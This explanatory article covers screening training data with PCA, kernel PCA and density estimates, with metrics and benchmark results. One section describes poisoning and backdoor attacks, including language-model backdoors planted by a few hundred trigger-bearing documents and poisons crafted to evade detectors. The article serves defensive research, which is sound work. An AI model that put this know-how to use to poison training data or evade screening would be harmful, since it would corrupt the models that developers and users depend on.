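# Finding anomalous, hard and poisoned training samples with principal component analysis and kernel density estimation

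## The task: which samples are sought, and how a detector is judged

Anomaly detection is the study of finding observations that differ markedly from the rest of a data set. Banks use it to stop fraudulent card payments, and factories use it to catch machines that are about to fail. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, count principal component analysis (PCA) and kernel density estimation (KDE) among the classic methods for this task. PCA finds the few directions in which the data vary most and rebuilds each point from its position along those directions alone. A point that differs a lot from its rebuilt version gets a high anomaly score. KDE estimates how densely the data lie at any spot by placing a small bump over every data point and adding up the bumps. A point in a sparse spot gets a high score.

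People who train machine learning models can apply the same methods to their own training data. A training set may hold millions of images or documents, many of them from the open internet, which is too many to inspect by hand. If there is time to inspect only five hundred, people can rank the samples by anomaly score and look at the five hundred that score highest. Whether they should delete a sample depends on why it scored high, and there are at least five possible reasons.

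### Five things a flag may mean

Take two training sets: photographs of animals, labelled by species, and film reviews, labelled positive or negative.

| Kind of sample | Among the photographs | Among the reviews | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another source (out-of-distribution, or OOD) | A car | A sentence that has nothing to do with films | Remove |
| Rare but valid | A LaPerm, an uncommon breed of cat | A review in verse | Keep, perhaps collect more |
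| Hard | A cat at dusk that could pass for a small dog | A sarcastic review that damns a film in words of praise | Keep |
| Mislabelled | A clear picture of a dog, labelled "cat" | A glowing review, labelled negative | Correct the label |
| Poisoned | A dog with a small patch in the corner of the picture, labelled "cat" | A hostile review with an odd phrase inserted, labelled positive | Remove, and find out where it came from |

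The car and the stray sentence are examples from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection. Their strict definition requires nearly all of the foreign distribution's probability to fall in a region where the reference distribution has almost none. The LaPerm example comes from Ruff and colleagues, who compare it with a dog. Among cats, the dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense because a different process produced it, whereas the LaPerm is an improbable sample from the cat distribution.

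In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) treat out-of-distribution (OOD) samples as candidates for removal, and rare samples as valid data that the data set may need more of. In theory the two are distinct, since the original distribution gives an OOD region a probability of exactly zero and a rare region a small positive one. But in a finite data set either kind of region may be empty, and a score computed from the data cannot determine which kind it is. Ruff and colleagues therefore treat the methods for finding anomalies and outliers as essentially the same.

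A hard sample is a legitimate one that models learn late, get wrong or classify with low confidence. Seedat and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include mislabelled, OOD and rare samples. In the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) lists four reasons why a classifier may fail on an input. The input may have ambiguous features that put it near the boundary between two classes, lie where labels are noisy, lie where training data are scarce, or belong to a class absent from training. Anomaly scores respond to scarcity and often to new classes, but they can miss ambiguous inputs. A photo of a cat at dusk, for example, may have hundreds of equally unclear neighbours, so its position would not be unusual.

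In the scheme of Seedat and colleagues, mislabelling changes the relation between input and label but leaves the distribution of inputs the same. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" therefore looks ordinary in the whole set and stands out only among the other samples labelled "cat". Even there it may differ only slightly, because real labelling errors are more common between similar classes. For example, a car is more likely to be labelled "truck" than "dog".

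A poisoned sample is one that somebody inserted or altered to change what the trained model does. It can also belong to another row of the table, as the mislabelled dog with the patch does, but it need not be hard. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. That subset was only 8% of the poisons when the network was trained from scratch, and around 90% when only the last layer was trained. They also tried dropping the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence during training, but this removed many clean images and failed to eliminate the poisons that made the attack succeed.

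### Feature vectors, scores and reference sets

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing pictures. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog whose fur resembles a cat's in texture and colour can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than cats of different breeds are to one another. Detectors therefore usually work on feature vectors. A sample's feature vector is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for it at a chosen layer, most often the last one before the output.

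The choice of network limits what any detector can find. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their feature vectors overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based detector did barely better than chance, with an AUROC (explained below) of 0.537. With networks trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection, they fitted a linear classifier directly to the features of familiar and foreign images, an advantage no real detector has. Even so, it could not cleanly separate the more difficult foreign sets from the familiar images. They conclude that such detectors establish whether a sample has unusual features, not whether it came from a different distribution. This matters less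 for someone choosing five hundred samples to read than for someone who wants to reject foreign inputs automatically, but it does mean that a low score is weak evidence that a sample belongs.

PCA and KDE detectors both give each feature vector $x$ a score $s(x)$, which is high for unusual samples, and flag the sample if $s(x) \ge \lambda$ for a threshold $\lambda$. The score depends on a reference set, the data from which the detector learns what is normal.

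Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the reference scores flags about one reference sample in twenty. If only 500 samples can be inspected, that limit sets the threshold at the 500th highest score. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks often pick a separate threshold for each set of test anomalies. That is impossible in real use, where the anomalies are unknown and one threshold has to work for all of them.

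Much of the literature deals with new inputs to a finished model, which the detector compares with trusted reference data. Screening a training set usually means comparing it with itself, so every sample is both tested and part of the reference. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of such data as a mixture, $(1-\eta)P^{+} + \eta P^{-}$, where $P^{+}$ produces the normal samples, $P^{-}$ produces the anomalies, and $\eta$ is the contamination, the share of the reference set that is anomalous. The larger $\eta$ is, the more the anomalies distort the estimate of what is normal. A clean reference set would avoid the problem, but data confidently verified as entirely normal are rare in practice. Ruff and colleagues add that KDE implicitly treats anomalies as spread evenly over the space. Several hundred poisoned samples that share one inserted phrase could easily form a cluster and violate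 that assumption.

### What poisoners want, and what they know

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, describes how poisoned samples can rotate the boundary of a simple street-sign classifier until stop signs fall on the speed-limit side. Ordinary performance tests usually reveal such general damage.

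Targeted poisoning changes a model's predictions on only one or a few inputs, so it is hard to detect from average accuracy. NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues introduced the first such attack, BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The trained network then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments that language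 models process). After training on 250 such documents, the models produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and wrote normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens, and the number needed hardly changed with the size of the model or the data. Poison can therefore make up a smaller share of a larger training set and still work, so a detector has to rank samples more accurately for a reviewer with a fixed budget to find any of it.

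Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted less than a day on Twitter in 2016, and mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In both cases the model kept learning from new data after release, which let outsiders supply harmful training samples.

Clean-label poisons have labels that look correct to a human checker, unlike the label "cat" on a picture of a dog. In one technique, feature collision, the attacker takes a correctly labelled picture of a dog and changes its pixels, too slightly for anyone to notice, until its feature vector nearly matches that of one particular picture of a cat. A network that trains on the altered picture tends to classify that cat as a dog. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same criterion of human inspection to text. NIST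 instead defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls the samples but not the labels, as when a criminal submits a file to a malware database and antivirus software labels it. Under either definition, looking at a flagged sample may not be enough to recognise it as poison.

A detector's success also depends on whether the attacker has planned for it. An attacker who ignores the detector may leave the poisons far from the clean data, where a score can find them. An adaptive attacker knows which detector is in use and chooses samples that score low. Yang and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who knows the network's architecture, the training procedure and the defence, but cannot influence the training run itself. They warn that filters which rely on poisons lying far from clean data break easily once an attacker packs the poisons close together or optimises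 them to evade detection. Adaptive attacks have already defeated defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model. Tramèr and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, circumvented 13 existing defences this way.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores 20 normal samples and 5 anomalies. The normal samples get the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20. The anomalies get 8.5, 15.5, 19.5, 22 and 25.

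AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal sample, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The 5 anomalies and 20 normal samples form 100 pairs. The anomaly at 8.5 outscores 8 normal samples, and the other four outscore 15, 19, 20 and 20. The anomaly scores higher in 82 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 82%, compared with 50% for chance.

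FPR95 does need a threshold, one that accepts 95% of the normal samples. Here it accepts 19 of the 20, so it lies just above 19. Two of the five anomalies, at 8.5 and 15.5, fall below it and pass as normal, so FPR95 is 40%. At this threshold the detector flags four samples, and three of them are anomalies. Precision, the share of flagged samples that are anomalous, is therefore 75%. Recall, the share of anomalies that the detector flags, is 60%.

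FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The name misleads many readers because papers on OOD detection often take the normal samples as the positives, so a "false positive" is a missed anomaly, not a false alarm. *In or Out?* (2023) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) define it this way. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) instead takes the anomalies as the positives. It lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of them, then counts the normal samples that raise false alarms. In the example, the threshold would have to drop to 8.5 to catch all five anomalies, since four of five is only 80%. The twelve normal samples with scores from 9 to 20 would then raise false alarms, and the same scores would give an FPR95 of 60%.

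Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that do not state which they use. The OpenOOD benchmark switched from treating normal samples as positives in *OpenOOD* (2022) to treating anomalies as positives in *OpenOOD v1.5*. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats anomalies as positives but sets the threshold using normal data. The choice of convention can greatly change the measured error rate. One simulated detector in the study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, with an AUROC of 84.68%, raised false alarms on 46.34% of normal samples at the threshold that caught 95% of anomalies, but missed 80.14% of anomalies at the threshold that accepted 95% of normal samples. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

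Low precision makes a reviewer read flagged training samples that aren't anomalous, and low recall leaves anomalies in the data. Precision also falls as anomalies become rarer, even when AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

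## PCA reconstruction error: computing it and making it work

PCA goes back to Karl Pearson, who in 1901 looked for the lines and planes closest to a set of points. A PCA detector fits such a plane to the reference set and scores each sample by its distance from the plane. This requires no labels or examples of anomalies. However, the textbook version works badly on neural network feature vectors, and most of the recent research concerns why and how to fix it.

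### The calculation

Suppose the reference set has $n$ feature vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each a list of $m$ numbers.

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ of the vectors and subtract it from each of them.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$, an $m \times m$ table of how strongly each pair of features varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. These are perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_m$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ that belongs to $u_j$ is the variance of the data along it. Keep the $k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. They span the principal subspace.
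4. Score any vector $z$ by its reconstruction error, $e(z) = \lVert (I - UU^\top)(z-\mu) \rVert$.

In the last formula, $U^\top(z-\mu)$ gives the point's coordinates along the $k$ directions, and multiplying by $U$ turns them back into a full vector. The error is the length of the difference between $z-\mu$ and this vector. By Pythagoras, its square is the sum of the squared coordinates along the $m-k$ directions that PCA discarded.

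The calculation needs little memory or compute, even for large data sets. ResNet50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features in its last layer before the output, so $\Sigma$ has about 4.2 million entries however many images there are, and it can be computed in one pass through the data.

The usual way to choose $k$ is by explained variance, the share of the total variance that lies along the directions kept:

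$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}$$

If the eigenvalues are 50, 30, 12, 5, 2 and 1, the first three directions explain 92% of the variance and the first four explain 97%, so a target of 90% gives $k=3$ and a target of 95% gives $k=4$. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept about 90% of the variance, which for ResNet50 meant 256 directions out of 2,048. Their detector, which combines PCA with another score, got worse only slowly as they reduced $k$, and still worked well at 70%.

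If $k$ is too small, the error includes ordinary variation among normal samples. If $k$ is too large, few directions are left to contribute to the error, and at $k=m$ it is zero for every point. Explained variance is only a rough guide to choosing $k$, because it depends only on the reference data. A direction in which normal samples hardly vary may be the one in which the anomalies differ, or it may be noise.

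### Six reference points and three candidates

This example uses six reference points in the plane: (-4, 0.1), (-3, -0.2), (-2, 0.1), (2, 0.1), (3, -0.2) and (4, 0.1). Their mean is (0, 0). The variance is 9.67 along the x-axis and 0.02 along the y-axis, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the first principal direction is the x-axis, which explains 99.8% of the variance. With $k=1$, the reconstruction error of a point is its distance from the x-axis, which is 0.1 or 0.2 for the reference points.

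Distance inside the subspace is a separate quantity. The standard measure of it is Hotelling's T-squared, named after the statistician Harold Hotelling:

$$T^2(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{(u_j^\top (z-\mu))^2}{\lambda_j}$$

It sums the squared coordinates along the kept directions, each divided by the variance in that direction. For the reference points here, it is at most 1.66.

| Candidate | Reconstruction error | $T^2$ |
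|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B = (3, 2) | 2 | 0.93 |
| C = (12, 0) | 0 | 14.9 |

B is ten times as far from the line as any reference point, so its reconstruction error is unusually high, but its $T^2$ is ordinary. C lies exactly on the line but three times as far out as the outermost reference point, so only its $T^2$ is unusually high. People who monitor factory processes often track both numbers for this reason. With $k=m$, $T^2$ becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance, which several other detectors use.

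A gets the lowest possible value on both measures, although it sits in the middle of an empty gap four units wide. PCA describes the reference data by a centre and a set of directions, so it cannot represent the gap. One remedy is a density estimate, which would give A a high anomaly score. Another is to fit PCA to each cluster separately. The right-hand cluster is centred at (3, 0) and has a variance of 0.67 along the x-axis. Relative to that cluster, A has a $T^2$ of 13.5, compared with at most 1.5 for the cluster's own members, but A's reconstruction error is still zero.

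Training a classifier pushes the classes apart, so we should expect gaps like this in its features. A strange picture whose features fall halfway between "cat" and "dog" may be in A's position.

### Why the plain score fails on network features

Guan and colleagues found that the reconstruction errors of familiar and foreign images largely overlapped, although they had expected foreign images to have larger errors. They tested a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K (1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes), using foreign images from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surfaces and patterns).

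To find out why, they split the error into two factors. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the centred vector $z-\mu$ and its projection onto the principal subspace. Then

$$e(z) = \lVert z-\mu \rVert \, \sin\theta$$

For candidate B above, the length is 3.61 and $\sin\theta$ is 0.555, so the error, which is their product, is 2. On all four foreign collections, the angles tended to be larger than for familiar images, as hoped, but the lengths tended to be smaller. Suppose a familiar image has a centred vector of length 20 with $\sin\theta = 0.5$, and a foreign image has one of length 12.5 with $\sin\theta = 0.8$. Both errors are 10, so the score doesn't separate the two images even though their angles differ.

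Guan and colleagues checked the difference in length by estimating the average squared length, allowing for the skewed distribution that network features usually have. Their lower bound for the familiar images was 393, above their upper bounds for the foreign collections, which ranged from 334 for Places to 388 for Textures. They could not explain why foreign images produce features that vary less.

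Their repair is to divide the error by the length of the original feature vector:

$$r(z) = \frac{e(z)}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

This is close to $\sin\theta$ but not identical, since the length in the denominator is measured from zero and not from the mean. By their own account the normalised error still separates familiar from foreign images only weakly. They therefore combine it with the energy score, a measure of how strongly the network responds to an image. The network computes a number $f_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and the combined score is

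$$D(x) = (1 - r)\,\log \sum_c \exp(f_c)$$

High values of $D$ indicate normal samples, so sorting in ascending order puts the most anomalous samples first. If two images both have a logarithm of 10, but one has $r = 0.5$ and the other has $r = 0.8$, their values of $D$ are 5 and 2, respectively.

On ImageNet-1K, adding the PCA term raised the energy score's average AUROC from 86.17% to 88.81% and lowered its FPR95 from 58.41% to 49.50%. In this section, FPR95 measures foreign images accepted as normal. Most of the gain came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 53.72% to 29.33%. On Places it fell only from 64.92% to 64.13%. Guan and colleagues' main result is an FPR95 of 18.66% and an AUROC of 95.78%, but that version also uses ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing the logits. ReAct without PCA already reached an FPR95 of 31.43% and an AUROC of 92.95%.

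The PCA term does not always help. With a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the energy score's AUROC by about one percentage point but slightly worsened its FPR95, from 24.71% to 25.19%.

### Kernel PCA

Fang, Tao and colleagues, in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025; journal version 2026), also blame the lengths of the vectors, but for a somewhat different reason. PCA must centre each new sample on the mean of the familiar data, because nobody knows the mean of the foreign data in advance. When foreign vectors differ in length from familiar ones, their mean is far from the familiar mean, and centring puts them in a misleading position relative to the subspace.

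They scale every vector to length 1 before doing anything else:

$$\phi_{\cos}(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

When the vectors are scaled first, the mean, covariance and subspace are all computed from the scaled vectors. Guan and colleagues instead fit the subspace to the raw vectors and divide only at the end. Scaling first keeps long vectors from dominating the covariance and brings the familiar and foreign means closer together.

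This is a simple case of kernel PCA, which applies a non-linear mapping $\phi$ to the data and then runs ordinary PCA on the result. A flat subspace in the mapped space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one. A kernel function gives the inner product of two mapped points, $k(z_1, z_2) = \phi(z_1)^\top\phi(z_2)$. PCA can be rewritten to use only these inner products, so we can use mappings that would be impossible to write out in full. For the scaling above, the kernel is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

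Fang and colleagues apply a second kernel to the scaled vectors, the Gaussian:

$$k(z_1, z_2) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert^2)$$

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It is also the bump usually placed on each data point in kernel density estimation. They chose it because, among vectors of length 1, familiar images lie closer to one another than to foreign images, and the kernel preserves that information.

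The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly the kernel falls off. If $\gamma$ is very large, every point is nearly perpendicular to every other in the mapped space, so PCA has no shared directions to find. If it is very small, the errors approach those of PCA without the Gaussian kernel. Detection is best somewhere in between, and Fang and colleagues list the need to tune the kernel as a limitation. Somebody screening a training set usually has no labelled anomalies to tune it on. One possible solution is to learn $\gamma$ from the class labels of the normal data, which gave Fang and colleagues better results than their hand-chosen value.

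### Avoiding the full kernel matrix

Standard kernel PCA needs the kernel value of every pair of reference points, which is about 1.6 trillion values for the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet-1K. Fang and colleagues avoid computing all of these by mapping each point to a vector with a few thousand coordinates, such that the inner product of two vectors approximates the Gaussian kernel value of the two points. They then run the four steps of ordinary PCA on the mapped vectors. They test two such mappings.

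**Random Fourier features** use randomly chosen cosine waves. For each of $M$ coordinates, one draws a random vector $\omega_i$ from a normal distribution with variance $2\gamma$ in every direction, and a random shift $u_i$ between 0 and $2\pi$. The coordinate is

$$\phi_i(z) = \sqrt{2/M}\,\cos(\omega_i^\top z + u_i)$$

Multiplying two points' matching coordinates and adding up the products gives, on average, exactly their Gaussian kernel. Using more coordinates reduces the random error, and Fang and colleagues use 4,096. The waves don't depend on the data.

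**The Nyström method** describes each point by its similarity to a set of landmarks, which are chosen from the reference data. One computes the kernel between $z$ and each landmark, and then multiplies the resulting list by a matrix that corrects for similarities among the landmarks themselves:

$$\phi(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top\,[k(z,\tilde z_1), \dots, k(z,\tilde z_M)]^\top$$

Here $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_M$ are the landmarks, and $V$ and $\Lambda$ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their kernel matrix, which has only $M \times M$ entries. Fang and colleagues use 2,048 landmarks.

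People often pick landmarks at random, but Fang and colleagues pick the training images to which the network responds least strongly, as measured by $\log\sum_c\exp(f_c)$. They argue that random landmarks fall mostly in the dense regions and cover the edges of the normal data poorly. Normal samples near the edges then have large reconstruction errors, so the threshold has to be higher, and foreign images pass as normal.

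The choice of landmarks mattered a good deal. Random landmarks gave an average AUROC of 87.17% on the four foreign collections, about the same as the 87.53% from random Fourier features. Using the images with the weakest response as landmarks raised the average to 91.02%, while using those with the strongest response lowered it to 83.79%.

When screening a training set, this choice could hide the samples that the reviewer is looking for. The images to which a network responds weakly probably include many hard, mislabelled and foreign samples. If errors are small near landmarks, as the argument of Fang and colleagues implies, these samples would have small errors when used as landmarks. The researchers did not test this, because they fitted the detector to the standard training set and scored separate test images. Random landmarks or random Fourier features look safer for screening, even though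 their benchmark results are lower. With either choice, contaminated reference data can still distort the subspace.

### Results on ImageNet-1K

The figures below, all percentages, are from Fang and colleagues, who used the same ResNet50 and four foreign collections as Guan and colleagues. The first five columns of figures give AUROC.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
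|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA | 52.01 | 44.86 | 45.19 | 87.77 | 57.46 | 84.41 |
| Cosine kernel | 83.41 | 79.93 | 73.83 | 98.29 | 83.86 | 58.40 |
| Cosine-Gaussian, random Fourier features | 89.32 | 83.74 | 78.91 | 98.14 | 87.53 | 48.60 |
| Cosine-Gaussian, Nyström | 91.18 | 90.20 | 85.30 | 97.41 | 91.02 | 38.15 |

Plain PCA does worse than chance on SUN and Places but works reasonably well on Textures. The foreign scene photographs in SUN and Places usually have smaller reconstruction errors than familiar images, as one would expect if their feature vectors are shorter.

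Scaling the vectors to length 1 accounts for most of the improvement, adding 26 percentage points to the average AUROC, while all the later changes together add 7 more. Of the four versions, the scaled one has the highest AUROC on Textures. Scaling takes one extra line of code and has no constant to tune, so it is a good first step for anyone trying PCA on network features.

The Gaussian kernel does not work without the scaling. With random Fourier features and unscaled vectors, its average AUROC was 50.60%, which is chance level. Fang and colleagues also tried other kernels on the scaled vectors. A polynomial kernel, which depends on inner products rather than distances, brought no gain. They say the same of the Laplacian kernel, which sums absolute differences between coordinates, but their figures are mixed. It reached 86.71% with Nyström landmarks, better than scaling alone, but only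 80.60% with random features.

A more flexible reconstruction method is not necessarily better. Fang and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each feature vector and then reconstructs it, and used the reconstruction error as the score. The AUROC was 82.79%, slightly below that of PCA on scaled vectors. They suggest that training a network to restore normal data accurately does not train it to restore foreign data badly.

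The best choice of $k$ also depends on the mapping. The Nyström version needed enough directions to explain more than 99% of the variance, while random Fourier features did better with a smaller share. A threshold that suits plain PCA therefore needs checking before it is used with kernel PCA.

The energy score on its own has an AUROC of 86.17% on this test and needs no reference set. PCA on scaled vectors does worse, while the best version of kernel PCA beats the energy score by about five points. Even that version passes 38% of the foreign images as normal at a threshold that rejects 5% of the familiar ones. All four collections consist of foreign images, so the table gives no direct evidence about hard, mislabelled or poisoned samples.

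### Which layer to use, and what it costs

To compare layers, Fang and colleagues tested kernel PCA with Nyström landmarks on the features from each of the four main blocks of ResNet50.

| Block | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 67.86 | 80.48 |
| 2 | 68.26 | 79.96 |
| 3 | 80.53 | 61.59 |
| 4 (nearest the output) | 91.02 | 38.15 |

Random Fourier features gave the same pattern, rising from 67.42% to 87.53%. Early blocks respond to fine visual detail, and later blocks to differences between classes. The foreign images in this test differ from the familiar ones mainly in what they depict, so it makes sense that the last block does best. It may not do best on anomalies that consist of fine detail, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture.

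Fang and colleagues also compared kernel PCA's speed and memory use with those of a nearest-neighbour detector, which scales vectors to length 1 in the same way and scores each sample by its distance to the reference data. The nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search all 1.28 million feature vectors, which took about 15.6 milliseconds per image and 20 gigabytes of memory, not counting the time the network needs to compute the features. Kernel PCA took 0.46 milliseconds and 93 megabytes with random Fourier features, and 0.21 milliseconds and 83 megabytes with Nyström landmarks. It was also more accurate than the nearest-neighbour detector, whose AUROC was 85.01%.

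The difference in speed matters most for a system that checks inputs as they arrive. At these rates, scoring the whole ImageNet-1K training set one image at a time would take about five and a half hours with nearest neighbours and under five minutes with Nyström landmarks. Somebody who screens a training set once can usually wait five hours, and may find the saving in memory more useful. Both savings grow with the size of the data set.

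### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbouring regions of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes each patch's features using information from all the others. Fang and colleagues repeated their test on a vision transformer that was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, then trained further, or fine-tuned, on ImageNet-1K.

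| Method | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 86.65 | 56.75 |
| Kernel PCA, random Fourier features | 87.34 | 51.25 |
| Energy score | 87.94 | 40.97 |
| Kernel PCA, Nyström | 88.92 | 41.92 |
| Both kernel PCA scores combined | 88.59 | 32.20 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 91.28 | 40.28 |
| NNGuide | 91.31 | 36.97 |

Mahalanobis++ measures the Mahalanobis distance after scaling the vectors to length 1, and NNGuide weights the network's confidence by similarity to the nearest training samples. Both methods beat each kernel PCA score used alone. Fang and colleagues describe the combination of their two scores as the new state of the art, which is true for FPR95 but not for AUROC. The combination's AUROC is also uneven, at 99.65% on iNaturalist but only 78.08% on Textures, where each score does much better alone.

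On ImageNet-1K, kernel PCA was ahead of its rivals on a convolutional network and behind some of them on a vision transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found nearly the reverse on smaller data sets. They compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with coarse and with fine labels) and TinyImageNet. The networks were either VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch or fine-tuned vision transformers. They sorted the foreign images into near, middle and far groups by similarity to the training data, and identified the scores that were statistically tied for best in each group.

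On VGG-13, scores computed from the logits did best for near images, and scores based on angles or distances to the class boundaries did best for far images. Reconstruction scores were seldom among the best. On the vision transformers, reconstruction scores and residual scores, which also measure what lies outside the principal subspace, were among the best in all three groups. Kernel PCA did best for the middle group on three of the four training sets.

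Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain this by neural collapse. When a classifier trains for long enough, the feature vectors of each class tend to bunch tightly around the class mean, and that mean lines up with the last layer's weights for the class. They measured the mismatch between means and weights on a scale where 0 is perfect alignment and 2 is no relation. VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13, and the vision transformers between 0.85 and 1.27. If the classes have collapsed, a sample's angle to the nearest class weight captures most of the information in its features. Otherwise the features keep a richer structure, partly left over from earlier training, which a subspace can describe better than a single direction per class.

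The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not train networks with different degrees of collapse to see whether the best scores would change, and they list that experiment as future work. They also built a predictor that uses measurements of a network's collapse to pick promising scores for it. The predictor worked when they trained it on VGG-13 and applied it to another convolutional network, ResNet-18, but it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length on fine-tuned vision transformers and 47 ImageNet models.

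The two sets of results may differ for reasons other than the type of network. The studies also differ in image size, number of classes, the scores they compared and how they measured success. Training matters too, since changing only the loss function of VGG-13 brought residual scores into the leading group for far images. On the ImageNet models that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier examined, Mahalanobis++ was the best score most often, which fits its strong results in the table above. The safest way to choose a score for a particular network is to mix a few hundred known anomalies into the data and see which score ranks them highest, although real anomalies may differ from the known ones.

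Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also fitted a separate principal subspace to each class and measured each image's reconstruction error in the subspace of its predicted class. For ordinary PCA, this beat the standard version, which uses a single subspace for all classes, in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on vision transformers. A single subspace has to be large enough to contain the differences between classes, so anomalies can fit inside it too. Spectral scores, which were designed to find poisoned samples, also treat each class separately. In a training set, though, the predicted class can be a poor choice, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label.

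### A second subspace for outliers

All the methods so far learn only from normal data. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a collection of known outliers. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for normal features and another for outlier features, and scores each sample by the difference between its two squared reconstruction errors:

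$$S(x) = E_{\text{out}}(x) - E_{\text{normal}}(x)$$

A normal sample should be easy to rebuild from the normal subspace and hard to rebuild from the outlier subspace, which gives a high $S$. A foreign sample should show the opposite pattern.

Ordinary PCA finds its directions by solving an eigenvalue problem once. RecOE instead adjusts both subspaces step by step while it fine-tunes the network itself, so the features change along with the subspaces. Besides the usual loss for classifying images correctly, training minimises three quantities:

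- the error of each sample in its own subspace;
- a penalty whenever a sample's error in the opposite subspace falls below a set margin;
- the overlap between the two subspaces.

The penalty for fitting the opposite subspace matters most. On CIFAR-10, removing it from the full method raised FPR95 from 4.36% to 29.19%. FPR95 was 14.89% without the term for a sample's own subspace and 4.77% without the overlap term.

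Shen and colleagues report that RecOE reaches an AUROC of 98.68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.82% for plain PCA and 93.80% for kernel PCA. Its FPR95 is about half the 8.95% of the best earlier method that also trains on outliers.

On ImageNet-1K, RecOE reached an average AUROC of 91.06% and an FPR95 of 36.32%. Shen and colleagues compare this with kernel PCA using random Fourier features, which reached 87.53% and 48.60%. But the Nyström version of kernel PCA reached 91.02% and 38.15% on the same four out-of-distribution datasets, without using outliers or changing the network. RecOE's FPR95 varied by about two percentage points between training runs, roughly as much as its lead over the Nyström version. On this benchmark, the second subspace and the fine-tuning therefore add little over kernel PCA with well-chosen landmarks.

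Performance also depends on the type of foreign image. On iNaturalist, RecOE let through only 7.85% of the foreign images. On Textures it let through 55.08%, more than the 46.05% that Shen and colleagues measured for plain PCA. The outliers for this test came from ImageNet-21K, a collection of labelled objects, and they may resemble iNaturalist images more than close-ups of surfaces.

In another test, Shen and colleagues took 100 ImageNet classes as normal and 800 others as outliers, which makes the two groups much more alike. Outlier exposure, an older method that trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers, had an FPR95 of 69.17% and an AUROC of 85.78%. RecOE improved FPR95 to 63.57% but worsened AUROC to 80.78%.

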